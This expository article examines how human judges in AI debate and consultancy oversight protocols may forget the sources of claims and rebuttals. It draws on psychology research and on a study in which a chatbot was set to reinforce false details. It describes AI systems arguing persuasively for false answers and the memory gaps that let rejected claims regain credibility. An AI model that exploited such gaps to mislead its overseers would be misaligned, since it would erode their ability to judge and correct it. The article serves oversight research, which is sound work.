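# Source memory failures and human oversight of AI-generated arguments

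## What must a human judge of AI arguments remember?

People can remember a claim after they have forgotten who made it or why they decided not to believe it. Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is remembering that one has encountered a claim before, from source memory, which is remembering where, when or from whom one got it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of how well people remember what they created with and without AI, uses this distinction. It matters for supervising advanced AI because some leading proposals ask a human to judge arguments that AI systems make for both true and false answers. The judge has to reject the false answers and keep rejecting them after the arguments are no longer on screen.

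### Supervising systems that know more

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human attention and a 2022 definition about systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-generated work could overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand.

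European law will require some of this supervision. As summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for one large group of these systems.

Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model merely learns to sound truthful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that an AI system's advantage probably lies less in computation than in facts about the world that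 people have not learned. That makes the judge's memory more important, because a judge who lacks the facts has only what they remember of the AI systems' statements, whereas one who lacks only computing power can sometimes recheck an answer later.

### How debate and consultancy work

Debate is the best-known proposal for helping such a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks by how much people can do themselves. On easy tasks, a person can show the AI system what to do. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise good work. On still harder tasks, the flaws may be too subtle for a person to find unaided, so a second AI system looks for them and the first can respond.

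In the proposed game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each system learns to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The full case for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues give a mathematical analogy in which a fast checking procedure, H, replaces the judge. A lone system can get H to accept an answer if there is some argument x for which H(question, x) is true, and the problems that can be solved this way make up the class NP. With an opponent, there must be an x such that H(question, x, y) is true for every reply y. With enough further exchanges, the same checker can settle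 any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play and a checker that makes no errors, so it is only an analogy for human judges.

An engineer might have to decide whether a protective coating speeds corrosion on steel bridges, with AI system A arguing that it does and system B arguing that it does not. Under the rules of Michael and colleagues' experiments, the engineer would first state a probability, say 50%, that the coating speeds corrosion. Both systems then write opening statements without seeing each other's. A cites inspections in which coated bridges rusted faster than bare ones, and B explains how the coating keeps water out. The engineer, A and B then take turns, and on each turn the engineer can ask questions and gives a new probability. B points out that all the coated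 bridges in A's inspections stood by the sea, where salt speeds rust. The engineer can accept a small penalty for another round or stop, and decides to stop with a final probability of 15%.

The penalty for each extra round is part of a scoring rule, log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges do best under this rule by reporting honest probabilities and stopping once another round would teach them too little to offset the penalty. The transcript stays on the screen throughout, so judges need to remember little during a short debate. But Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which a person can understand only three at a time, and suspected that people would judge it less well.

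Later experiments changed how the debates were run. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had both debaters write at the same time in each of three rounds, and in one variant let the judge speak between rounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used six turns: two openings that laid out favourable facts, two arguments and two rebuttals. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a weaker AI model as the judge and trained the debaters on its verdicts. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

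In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before choosing. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits, so that the judge had as much argument to read per round as in a debate. In a consultancy the engineer would hear only from A, and the fact about the sea might come out only if the engineer asked where the bridges stood. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in an interaction structured the same way.

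### Why judges hear good arguments for false answers

Irving and colleagues proposed letting both systems choose what to argue, even if they give the same answer, and hoped that training would lead both to honesty. They assigned one debater to lie only in experiments. Human debaters may prefer to tell the truth, and a debate between two honest people would reveal little about whether lying is a winning strategy. If an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the better strategy. Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues did not, though one of their prompts told the critic to present the strongest evidence against a solution that could well be right.

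There is also a practical reason to give each answer an able advocate. A protocol is most useful when nobody knows which answer is true, and then the only way to make sure the true one is well defended is to defend both. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy for a different purpose, as a worst case of RLHF in which a system that knows more than the judge sets out to mislead. Because the consultant is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, a judge also gains nothing by always or never trusting the consultant.

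*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that debate rewards persuasion, so a lying model can win by being more convincing than the truthful one. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, replied that the judge has to rely on the other debater to expose lies and manipulation, and can refuse to credit a debater who argues in bad faith. That is a fair answer during the debate, but afterwards the judge has to remember the opponent's objections without the opponent's help.

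A judge who reaches the right verdict may have believed the wrong answer along the way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person choosing a holiday first prefers Bali to Alaska, then hears that their passport will not arrive in time, then hears that an expedited service takes only two weeks. To follow the debate, the person has to take up and drop beliefs in quick succession, each supported by an argument.

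### What the engineer needs three weeks later

Three weeks after the debate, the engineer is writing a maintenance recommendation without the transcript when the idea that the coating speeds corrosion comes to mind. How the engineer uses this idea depends on whether they also remember that it came from an AI, that the AI was assigned to argue that side, and that B rebutted it.

If the engineer forgets that an AI made the claim, they may attribute it to a colleague or an inspection report. They may then trust it more, and will not know to look for the debate transcript. But remembering only that an AI made the claim does little to help them tell the true claim from the false one. B is also an AI, so they have as much reason to doubt the rebuttal as the claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, ran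 both debaters on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

When systems are assigned positions, the judge must remember the assignment. If a coin toss decided that A would argue against the coating, A would have done so whether or not the coating was harmful. The fact that A made the claim is then no evidence for it, and the engineer should weigh only the content of the arguments. An engineer who forgets the assignment may take the claim for an ordinary answer from an assistant that is right, say, nine times in ten. If the engineer's belief in the claim started at 50%, that mistake alone would raise it to 90%, because the engineer would be using a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 1. The error is especially serious after a consultancy, where no opponent has given a reason to doubt the claim. In the original game, systems pick their own answers, so there is no assignment to remember, but the judge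 should still keep in mind that each system was trying to win.

Remembering the assignment brings the engineer back only to 50%. Learning that the coated bridges stood by the sea brought the figure down to 15%. An engineer who forgets this but remembers the inspections has no answer to the argument, and may advise against the coating just to be safe. The engineer can still write a sound recommendation after forgetting that AI systems were involved, as long as they remember where the bridges stood. Remembering that B refuted the claim, but not how, may also be enough until a colleague brings up the same inspections and asks what was wrong with them.

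Debate can leave a judge with no rebuttal to remember for some arguments. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short, but Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might go on believing a more emotionally convincing argument that the winner hadn't addressed. Suppose A had also described a coated footbridge that rusted through in two winters. B could have won on the inspections without mentioning the footbridge, and the engineer would remember that story without a rebuttal.

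### Discounting and drift

To discount a claim is to give it less weight because of some reason to distrust it, such as a rebuttal or the knowledge that its source had to argue for it. Drift is a later rise in the judge's belief in a discounted AI claim, with no new evidence in its favour. Its size is how much the belief rises between the end of the debate and the time the judge uses the claim. The engineer left the debate at 15%. If the engineer puts the claim at 40% three weeks later, having learned nothing more about coatings, the engineer's belief has drifted by 25 points. Psychologists have long studied a related effect, the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message gains influence over time.

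A false claim stays harmless only if the judge discounts it at first and keeps discounting it for as long as they remember it. An engineer who leaves the debate 70% confident in the claim fails the first condition. A persuasive liar has won them over, and a better memory would only preserve the mistake. An engineer who forgets the whole debate, including the claim, has no belief left to drift and will probably look the matter up. The second condition fails when item memory for the claim outlasts memory of the reasons for rejecting it.

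Asking the engineer only once, after three weeks, could not distinguish a failure to discount from drift, since a belief of 40% might have been there from the start. Telling them apart takes one measurement just after the debate and another later. The protocols already provide the first, because the judge's final probability is part of the verdict, but they don't cover the period that follows. Michael and colleagues showed every participant the correct answer as soon as a debate ended, to help judges improve, and noted that a working debate system might have no such answer to show. Without one, the engineer would leave with only the verdict and any remembered reasons for it.

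## How do people work out where a memory came from, and why do they get it wrong?

Memories rarely come labelled with their source. When the engineer recalls the idea that the coating speeds corrosion three weeks later, it probably isn't labelled "system A", so the engineer has to work out where it came from. Psychologists call the judgments people make to do this "source monitoring".

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people infer the source of a memory from the qualities of the experience, sometimes quickly and sometimes with deliberate effort. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that people store some features of an event, such as the place, the people, the colours, the emotions and their own thoughts at the time, and later recall some of what they stored. People then infer the source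 by comparing what they recall with what they expect a memory of that kind to contain.

Memories of real events usually contain more detail about sights, places and times, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the effort of imagining. An engineer who remembers flaking paint and traffic noise overhead will conclude that they once stood under the bridge, while one who mainly remembers trying to picture the rust will conclude that they imagined it. But the two kinds of memory overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Johnson and Mitchell describe older experiments in which people heard words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" and later remembered hearing "needle", presumably because they had thought of it while listening. Correct and mistaken judgments come from the same process, so a mistake may not feel any different.

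The judge of an AI debate has few features to tell the sources apart. Both systems write in the same window, on the same afternoon and about the same bridges, and they may be the same model. The judge's own thinking can add to the confusion, because an engineer who worked through A's argument step by step may later remember the reasoning and think the conclusion was their own.

### Quick and deliberate judgments

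People make most source judgments quickly, based on the amount and kind of detail that comes to mind. The idea about the coating comes with facts about particular bridges, so the engineer assumes it came from an inspection report. A deliberate judgment takes longer because the person searches for further memories and reasons about them. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone has a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then remembers that Frank was out of town. The engineer might realise that they never received an inspection report on those bridges. People are more likely to judge deliberately when a mistake would have serious consequences.

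Quick judgments fail when the features that would identify the source are missing or fit more than one source. Someone who is distracted, or absorbed in their own feelings, may store a claim without binding it to the person who made it. Binding joins the features of an event into one memory, and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is central to it. After poor binding, the engineer might remember the inspections and system A, but not that the two belong together. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention during learning can harm source memory more than recognition of the item itself. Even someone who paid full attention can confuse two similar sources, because the features they remember fit both.

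Binding can fail within seconds. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes experiments in which people saw the name of a colour in black letters and a patch of colour, one after the other, and easily judged whether they matched. When they were then unexpectedly asked which colour the patch had been, they were as likely to choose the colour the word had named as the correct one. They remembered both colours but not which had been the word and which the patch.

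Deliberate judgments need time and attention, so they fail when a person is hurried or busy with something else. They also fail when the person accepts too little evidence or gives the wrong features too much weight. Both kinds of judgment get harder as the memory ages, because the person can recall fewer of its features and has fewer other memories to check them against.

Even so, people can often identify a source from a vague memory. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel, in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, found that people often named the right source for items they knew they had come across, without recalling any details of the encounter. A faint sense that the coating claim came from the losing side might prompt the engineer to look for the transcript.

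### Source amnesia, in patients and in everyone else

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described reading a story to a patient with amnesia. When he questioned her a few minutes later, she could recall details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had passed through her mind by chance. The term "source amnesia" came later, from research on hypnosis. As Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1991) recount in *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging*, Evans and Thorn (1966) read three obscure facts to people under hypnosis. Some could later recall at least one fact without remembering that the experimenter had told it to them.

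Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied source amnesia systematically in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two experimenters told people made-up facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, which they could not have learned anywhere else. Later, people answered questions about these facts and said how they knew each answer. The researchers also asked about real facts, such as Picasso's profession, so that "school" or "television" was sometimes a sensible reply.

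Eight patients with severe memory disorders took the test after seconds or minutes. Of 24 students, half took it after 20 minutes and half after a week. After a week, the students recalled the facts only as well as the patients did, which made it possible to compare the two groups' memory for sources. The last three columns of the table cover only the facts that people recalled.

| Group and delay | Facts recalled | Named the right experimenter | Named the wrong experimenter | Named neither |
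|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, one week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

People who named neither experimenter said they were guessing or gave an outside source. One patient correctly recalled that Henry Fonda was supposed to be allergic to cats, but said she had read it in a newspaper. The students seldom made this mistake. After a week they usually knew that one of the experimenters had told them the fact, but they often didn't know which one. When they named an experimenter, they were right about 88% of the time after 20 minutes and 64% after a week, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

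These results suggest that a judge with a healthy memory is more likely to mix up the two debaters than to forget the debate. Mixing them up could be just as harmful. If the engineer remembers that B won but wrongly thinks B cited the inspections, the rejected claim seems to have the winner's support.

The students had more help remembering the source than the engineer would. Schacter and colleagues told them beforehand to remember who said what, and tested them with both experimenters in the room. An engineer with no reminder of the debate may be much more likely to credit the claim to a colleague or a report. Schacter and colleagues also allowed that, after months or years, healthy people might show as much source amnesia as the patients. For example, most Americans know that George Washington was the first president, but few could say who told them.

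Age can make source memory worse. In the 1991 study, Schacter and colleagues showed older and younger adults a videotape of a man and a woman reading made-up facts. Some older adults saw it more often, so that they recalled as many facts as the younger adults. The older adults were still worse at remembering who had read each fact when the speakers took turns reading long blocks, but not when they alternated at random.

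### Mistaking familiarity for something else

A claim can still feel familiar after people have forgotten its source, and they may then explain the familiarity wrongly. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had 40 students read aloud the names of 40 people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half the students gave the names their full attention, while the other half also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits.

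Jacoby and colleagues then told the students that nobody on the list was famous. Next, the students had to pick out the famous names from a mixture of old names from the list, new names of famous people, and new names of people who were not famous. Anyone who remembered reading a name on the list could safely reject it. If students still called an old name famous more often than a new name of someone who was not famous, they must have found the old name familiar without remembering why.

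The students who had read with full attention called 19% of the old names famous, compared with 31% of the new non-famous names, because remembering the list protected them from the mistake. The distracted students called 27% of the old names famous, compared with 17% of the new ones. On a separate test, the distracted students recognised only 30% of the names they had read, compared with 63% for the others.

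In another experiment, all the students read the names with full attention, but half had to listen for odd numbers while they later judged which names were famous. The distracted students called 28% of the old names famous and 14% of the new ones, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. Both groups had learned the names under the same conditions, so the difference came from how they used their memories during the test. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that recollecting a source is a separate act that takes attention. They excluded 11 people who did badly on the listening task. Those people had judged the names much like the undistracted students, perhaps because they could not stop checking their memories.

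People may also fail to check where a memory came from when they have attention to spare. Jacoby and colleagues report related work in which people misjudged whether names were famous, but could have avoided these mistakes if asked directly whether they had read the name before. The engineer might likewise be able to say, if asked, that the coating claim came from a debate, but still put it in the recommendation without considering its source.

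In other experiments by Jacoby and colleagues, longer delays had effects similar to those of distraction. But a name shown for two seconds leaves much less to remember than a debate in which a judge asked questions and weighed replies, so the rates for names may not apply to arguments.

People also mistake familiar ideas for their own, an error that psychologists call unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four students take turns giving examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and afterwards to think of ones that nobody had mentioned. According to a book passage quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the students plagiarised at least one example when recalling their own, and 70% did so when thinking of new ones. The rate per answer was far lower, between 3% and 9% according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia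 Real?* (2018).

Brown and Murphy's students plagiarised more in written tasks than in spoken ones, which is a concern for debates that judges read on a screen. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles, and then plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. How much they plagiarised also depended on the length of the delay before the test.

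### Does source memory fade faster than item memory?

Researchers disagree about whether source memory always fades faster than item memory. If it does, a long enough delay would put every judge at risk of drift.

Schacter and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which students saw photographs of faces in two rooms. Two days later, the students were right 96% of the time when picking out the faces they had seen, but only 58% of the time when naming the room, barely better than guessing. This seems to support the idea that memory for the rooms faded faster than memory for the faces, but a single test cannot show how fast either faded, because the students may hardly have noticed the room in the first place.

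Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan tested students at two delays and found that they recalled both facts and sources less well after the longer one. It is hard to say which decline was steeper, because someone guessing would name the right experimenter half the time but would almost never produce the right fact.

Bornstein and LeCompte (1995), in *A comparison of item and source forgetting*, tested people immediately and after 30 minutes, 48 hours and a week. Contrary to earlier research, they found no difference in how fast item and source memory faded. In a second experiment, people were better at telling their own ideas from outside ones than at telling two outside sources apart, but both abilities declined at the same rate as item memory.

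Other studies give mixed evidence on whether item memory or source memory fades faster. In *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective experience*, people recalled fewer items after a longer delay but remembered the context of those items about as well as before. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* found that, over 12 hours, people who slept scored slightly higher on source memory than people who stayed awake (0.61 versus 0.57), while their item memory did not reliably differ. *Dissociated Forgetting Patterns in Item Versus Source Memory* considers a theory that forgetting depends on whether the hippocampus holds a memory. Under this theory, item memory should be especially vulnerable soon after learning because it does not have to be held in the hippocampus. Which kind of memory fades faster might therefore depend on how much time has passed.

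A judge could be at risk even if memory for a claim and memory for its source fade at the same rate, because source memory often starts out weaker. Recognising a claim takes less complete information than naming its source, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. So after almost any delay, the engineer will recognise some claims without remembering where they came from.

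The judge also needs to remember the rebuttal, but may forget parts of it sooner than the claim. In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, people retold two short stories immediately, after a few days and after a month. They forgot secondary details faster than central events. The engineer may see the rusting of the coated bridges as the central event in A's argument and their location by the sea as a secondary detail, and so forget the location sooner.

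### Guessing the source from what the claim says

When people cannot remember a source, they guess, and tend to choose one that fits the content. Someone may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it matches the paper's politics. Guessing this way works well enough in ordinary life, where reliable sources make sensible claims more often than unreliable ones.

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands. Half were believable, such as one about glucose tablets that had done well in a standardised test, and half were not, such as one claiming that only a certain brand of cornflakes made breakfast irresistible. A label above each statement identified it as an advertisement or a press release from an independent product-testing institute. The students rated each statement's credibility from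 −3 to +3, then spent about ten minutes memorising digits. Afterwards they rated the statements again without the labels, mixed with 80 new ones, and said where each one they recognised had come from.

At first, believable statements scored an average of 1.37 with the institute's label and 0.66 with the advertising label. Ten minutes later, the average for the institute's label had fallen to 0.91, while the average for the advertising label had barely changed, at 0.64. The students had largely forgotten the labels, and when they could not remember where a statement came from, they were more likely to attribute it to advertising if it was hard to believe.

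This kind of guessing is risky after an AI debate because each system tries to make its answer believable, whether or not it is true. If A argued well, its claim about the coating sounds like something from an inspection report, and an engineer who has forgotten the debate may decide that it came from one. But the engineer chose that source only because the claim sounded plausible, so trusting the claim more because of the source counts its plausibility twice.

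People also guess from experience. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains that when people cannot remember an item's source, they choose sources roughly in proportion to how often each one supplied items of that kind. An engineer who gets most of their facts about corrosion from colleagues would tend to credit a colleague with a corrosion claim whose source they had forgotten.

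A source's reliability can also affect how well people remember what came from it. Bell and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which "Hans" always told the truth, "Paul" always lied and "Fritz" told the truth half the time. People remembered which statements came from Hans and Paul better than they remembered which came from Fritz. An AI consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, is like Fritz. If people treat AI sources the same way, they may remember which claims came from the consultant less well than they would remember which came from a known liar.

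People also can't use their confidence to tell whether a guess about a source is right. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, found that people were more confident about an item's source when they remembered the item itself well, but no more accurate. The engineer may therefore be most confident in their mistakes about the arguments that impressed them most.

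## Do people remember that a claim came from an AI?

Soon after reading statements from a mixture of chatbots and human-written websites, people recognise most of the statements but hardly remember which kind of site each came from. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, found this in an online experiment with 101 German speakers, who had no reason to think the source mattered. A judge in a debate would probably do better, because they know from the start that the speakers are AI systems trying to win, but the result is a warning for situations where nothing draws people's attention to the source.

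### Six websites and a pub quiz

Metzger and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were researching for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites. Three offered text written by AI, like ChatGPT, and three offered text written by people, like Wikipedia, but nobody pointed out this division. The participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each inside a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers picked statements that most people would be unsure about and assigned them to sites at random, so the content gave no clue to the source.

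After an unrelated task, the participants took a surprise memory test. It mixed the 84 old statements with 42 new ones, and the participants labeled each statement as new or as coming from a particular site.

The wrong answers were as informative as the right ones because they showed whether people remembered the type of source. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT's site that volleyball began in Massachusetts. If they forget the site but remember that it was a chatbot, they will guess among the three chatbots, and if they are wrong, they will have picked another chatbot, such as Gemini. If they also forget that it was a chatbot, they might just as easily choose Wikipedia. Social psychologists introduced this "Who said what?" method in 1978 and have used it to test whether people sort speakers by attributes such as gender or age.

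### Separating memory from guessing

Counting mistakes alone would be misleading, because someone who answers "Gemini" may remember that the source was a chatbot or may have guessed blindly. Metzger and colleagues separated the two with a multinomial processing tree model, which treats each answer as the end of a path through several mental steps, each with its own probability. The researchers then look for the probabilities that best reproduce how often people gave each answer.

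A person recognises a statement from an AI site with probability D. If they recognise it, they remember the exact site with probability c. If they don't remember the exact site, they remember with probability d that it was an AI site, and guess which of the three AI sites it was. If they don't remember that either, they guess with probability a that it was an AI site, and then pick one. A person who doesn't recognise the statement guesses with probability b that it is old, and then guesses a site in the same way. Statements from human sites follow the same steps, with their own values of c and d.

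| Parameter | What it measures | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Recognising a statement as old or new | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| c | Remembering the exact site | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| d | Remembering the kind of site, but not which one | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| b | Guessing that an unrecognised statement is old | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| a | Guessing that the site was an AI site | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The probability that someone calls a statement from an AI site "old" and attributes it to any AI site is D[c + (1 − c)(d + (1 − d)a)] + (1 − D)ba. The probability that they call it "old" is D + (1 − D)b. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of these "old" answers that name the right kind of site.

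Out of 1,000 statements from AI sites, participants would recognise 790 and remember the exact site for about 8. With d at zero, they would have to guess the kind of site for the other 782 they recognised, and 51% of those guesses, or 399, would be an AI site. They would also call about 95 of the 210 unrecognised statements old, and assign 48 of those to an AI site. In total, they would call about 885 statements old and assign 455 of them, or 51%, to an AI site, which is close to chance. The same calculation for human sites gives 56%.

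The standard error of d for AI sites is 0.06, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.12, but even that would raise the 51% only to about 57%. The difference between the estimates for AI sites (0.00) and human sites (0.12) is too uncertain to show that people remember human sites better.

The results also don't show that people ignore AI authorship in particular. Participants hardly remembered any of the websites, and Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have paid attention to sources. Nobody had asked them to, and no label marked a statement as AI-written. The researchers plan a follow-up in the United States that makes the sources more prominent.

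### What an explicit label adds

Explicit labels don't guarantee that people will notice an AI source. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short nutrition text written by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, was the author. Later in the survey, the researchers asked whether the text had come with any information about its author. Only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) said that it had, and 135 (35%) could say that the author was an AI.

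Given the short delay, most of the others had probably never taken in the note, rather than read it and forgotten it. A better memory would not help a judge who never took in the note. König and colleagues also acknowledge that members of an online panel may not have read carefully, although all had passed two attention checks.

People also rarely mentioned AI when they passed the information on. Before asking about the source, the researchers had asked everyone to retell the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message, 17 (3%) mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had never seen the note, but even if all 17 were among those who had, the rate in that group would be only about 6%. If the engineer passes on A's claim about the coating in the same way, the colleague who receives it won't be told that it came from an AI.

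Judges may remember sources better in a debate than in a consultancy. König and colleagues point to a theory that readers check sources mainly when they come across conflicting information, and their participants read only one text. In a debate, the two systems contradict each other throughout, so the judge has more reason to keep track of who said what than a consultancy judge, who hears only one side.

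The people who identified the AI source tended to be more educated and to know more about nutrition. That is less encouraging for oversight, because a judge often has far less expertise in the subject than the AI systems. An engineer who is new to corrosion might concentrate so hard on following the argument that they pay little attention to its source.

### Putting an AI's idea into one's own words

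People are especially bad at remembering that an idea came from an AI if they wrote it up themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 adults in the United States and Britain for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, participants thought of the ideas themselves, and for the other half they had to copy them from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, writing half of the sentences themselves and copying half from the chatbot, so every participant produced all four combinations of idea source and sentence source.

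About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. When they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether its idea had come from them alone or with AI support, and then said the same for its wording. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model that Zindulka and colleagues fitted to the answers.

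| Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Right about the idea | Right about the wording | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had come up with an idea and worded it themselves, the odds that they correctly remembered whose idea it was were about 12 to 1. The odds were 95% lower, about 0.6 to 1, when people had put an AI's idea into their own words, and 86% lower when the AI had worded the person's idea.

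An accuracy of 37.7% is worse than guessing, so forgetting alone cannot explain it. One likely cause is that people used the wording as a clue to where the idea came from. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and they usually remembered whether they had written the sentence. If they assumed that the idea came from the same source, they would be right when one source had supplied both and wrong when the sources differed. Consistent with this, Zindulka and colleagues found that answers to the questions about the idea and the wording were so closely linked that a joint model of both could not reproduce the pattern.

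People also leaned towards claiming ideas as their own. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial model similar to Metzger and colleagues', and estimated that people remembered, rather than guessed, the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised. When they guessed, they chose themselves 57% of the time. Ideas rarely come with sights or sounds that mark them as someone else's, and working on an idea may make it feel more like one's own.

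These two tendencies may explain why accuracy differed so much between the mixed cases. When people had written up an AI's idea, the wording and their tendency to credit themselves both favoured the wrong answer. When the AI had written up their idea, the wording still favoured the wrong answer but the tendency to credit themselves favoured the right one, and accuracy was 64%.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent, because people did better when the idea and the wording had the same source. But some of that advantage may not come from memory. A person who guessed the idea's source from its wording would have done well in the consistent cases without remembering anything about the idea.

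At the end, the participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for wording. When they had written up an AI's idea, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

This suggests a risk for judges who summarise arguments in their own words. Suppose the engineer notes during the debate that "coated bridges near here rust faster than bare ones". Three weeks later, the engineer may recognise the sentence as their own and assume they worked out the point themselves. Copying A's words into the notes might keep the source clearer, even if the engineer understood the argument less well.

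Nobody seems to have tested this with judges. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that summarising and paraphrasing would make the source even harder to remember, because both build directly on existing text, while tasks that need more personal reasoning might make it easier to remember who did what. Participants in the experiment wrote sentences that adopted the AI's ideas as solutions, whereas a judge may write down a claim with a reason to reject it, or start the note with "A claims that". The risk of forgetting the source is greatest when a note records only the content of a claim.

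### False memories after talking with a chatbot

In another group of experiments, an AI gives people false details about something they have seen or read, and researchers later ask whether those details were in the original. A person who says yes has usually attributed the AI's claim to a better source, as the engineer would if they mistook A's claim for part of an inspection report.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. All but a control group then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Participants answered in a written survey, with a scripted chatbot, or with a chatbot that generated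 replies to their answers. The researchers had told the generative chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so a person who answered yes to the camera question might read that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' car.

Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
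|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the survey or the scripted chatbot, so its replies added to the harm done by the misleading questions. A week later, those false memories had persisted but not increased. The control group's errors had nearly doubled, which shrank the gap between the two groups from about 26 percentage points to 16. People who had talked with the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

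This doesn't show that false claims stay at the same strength after a debate. The participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot and had been given no reason to distrust it, so they had no earlier rejection of its claims to forget. They had also said yes to the false details themselves before the chatbot praised their answers. In a debate, the judge hears an opponent challenge such claims.

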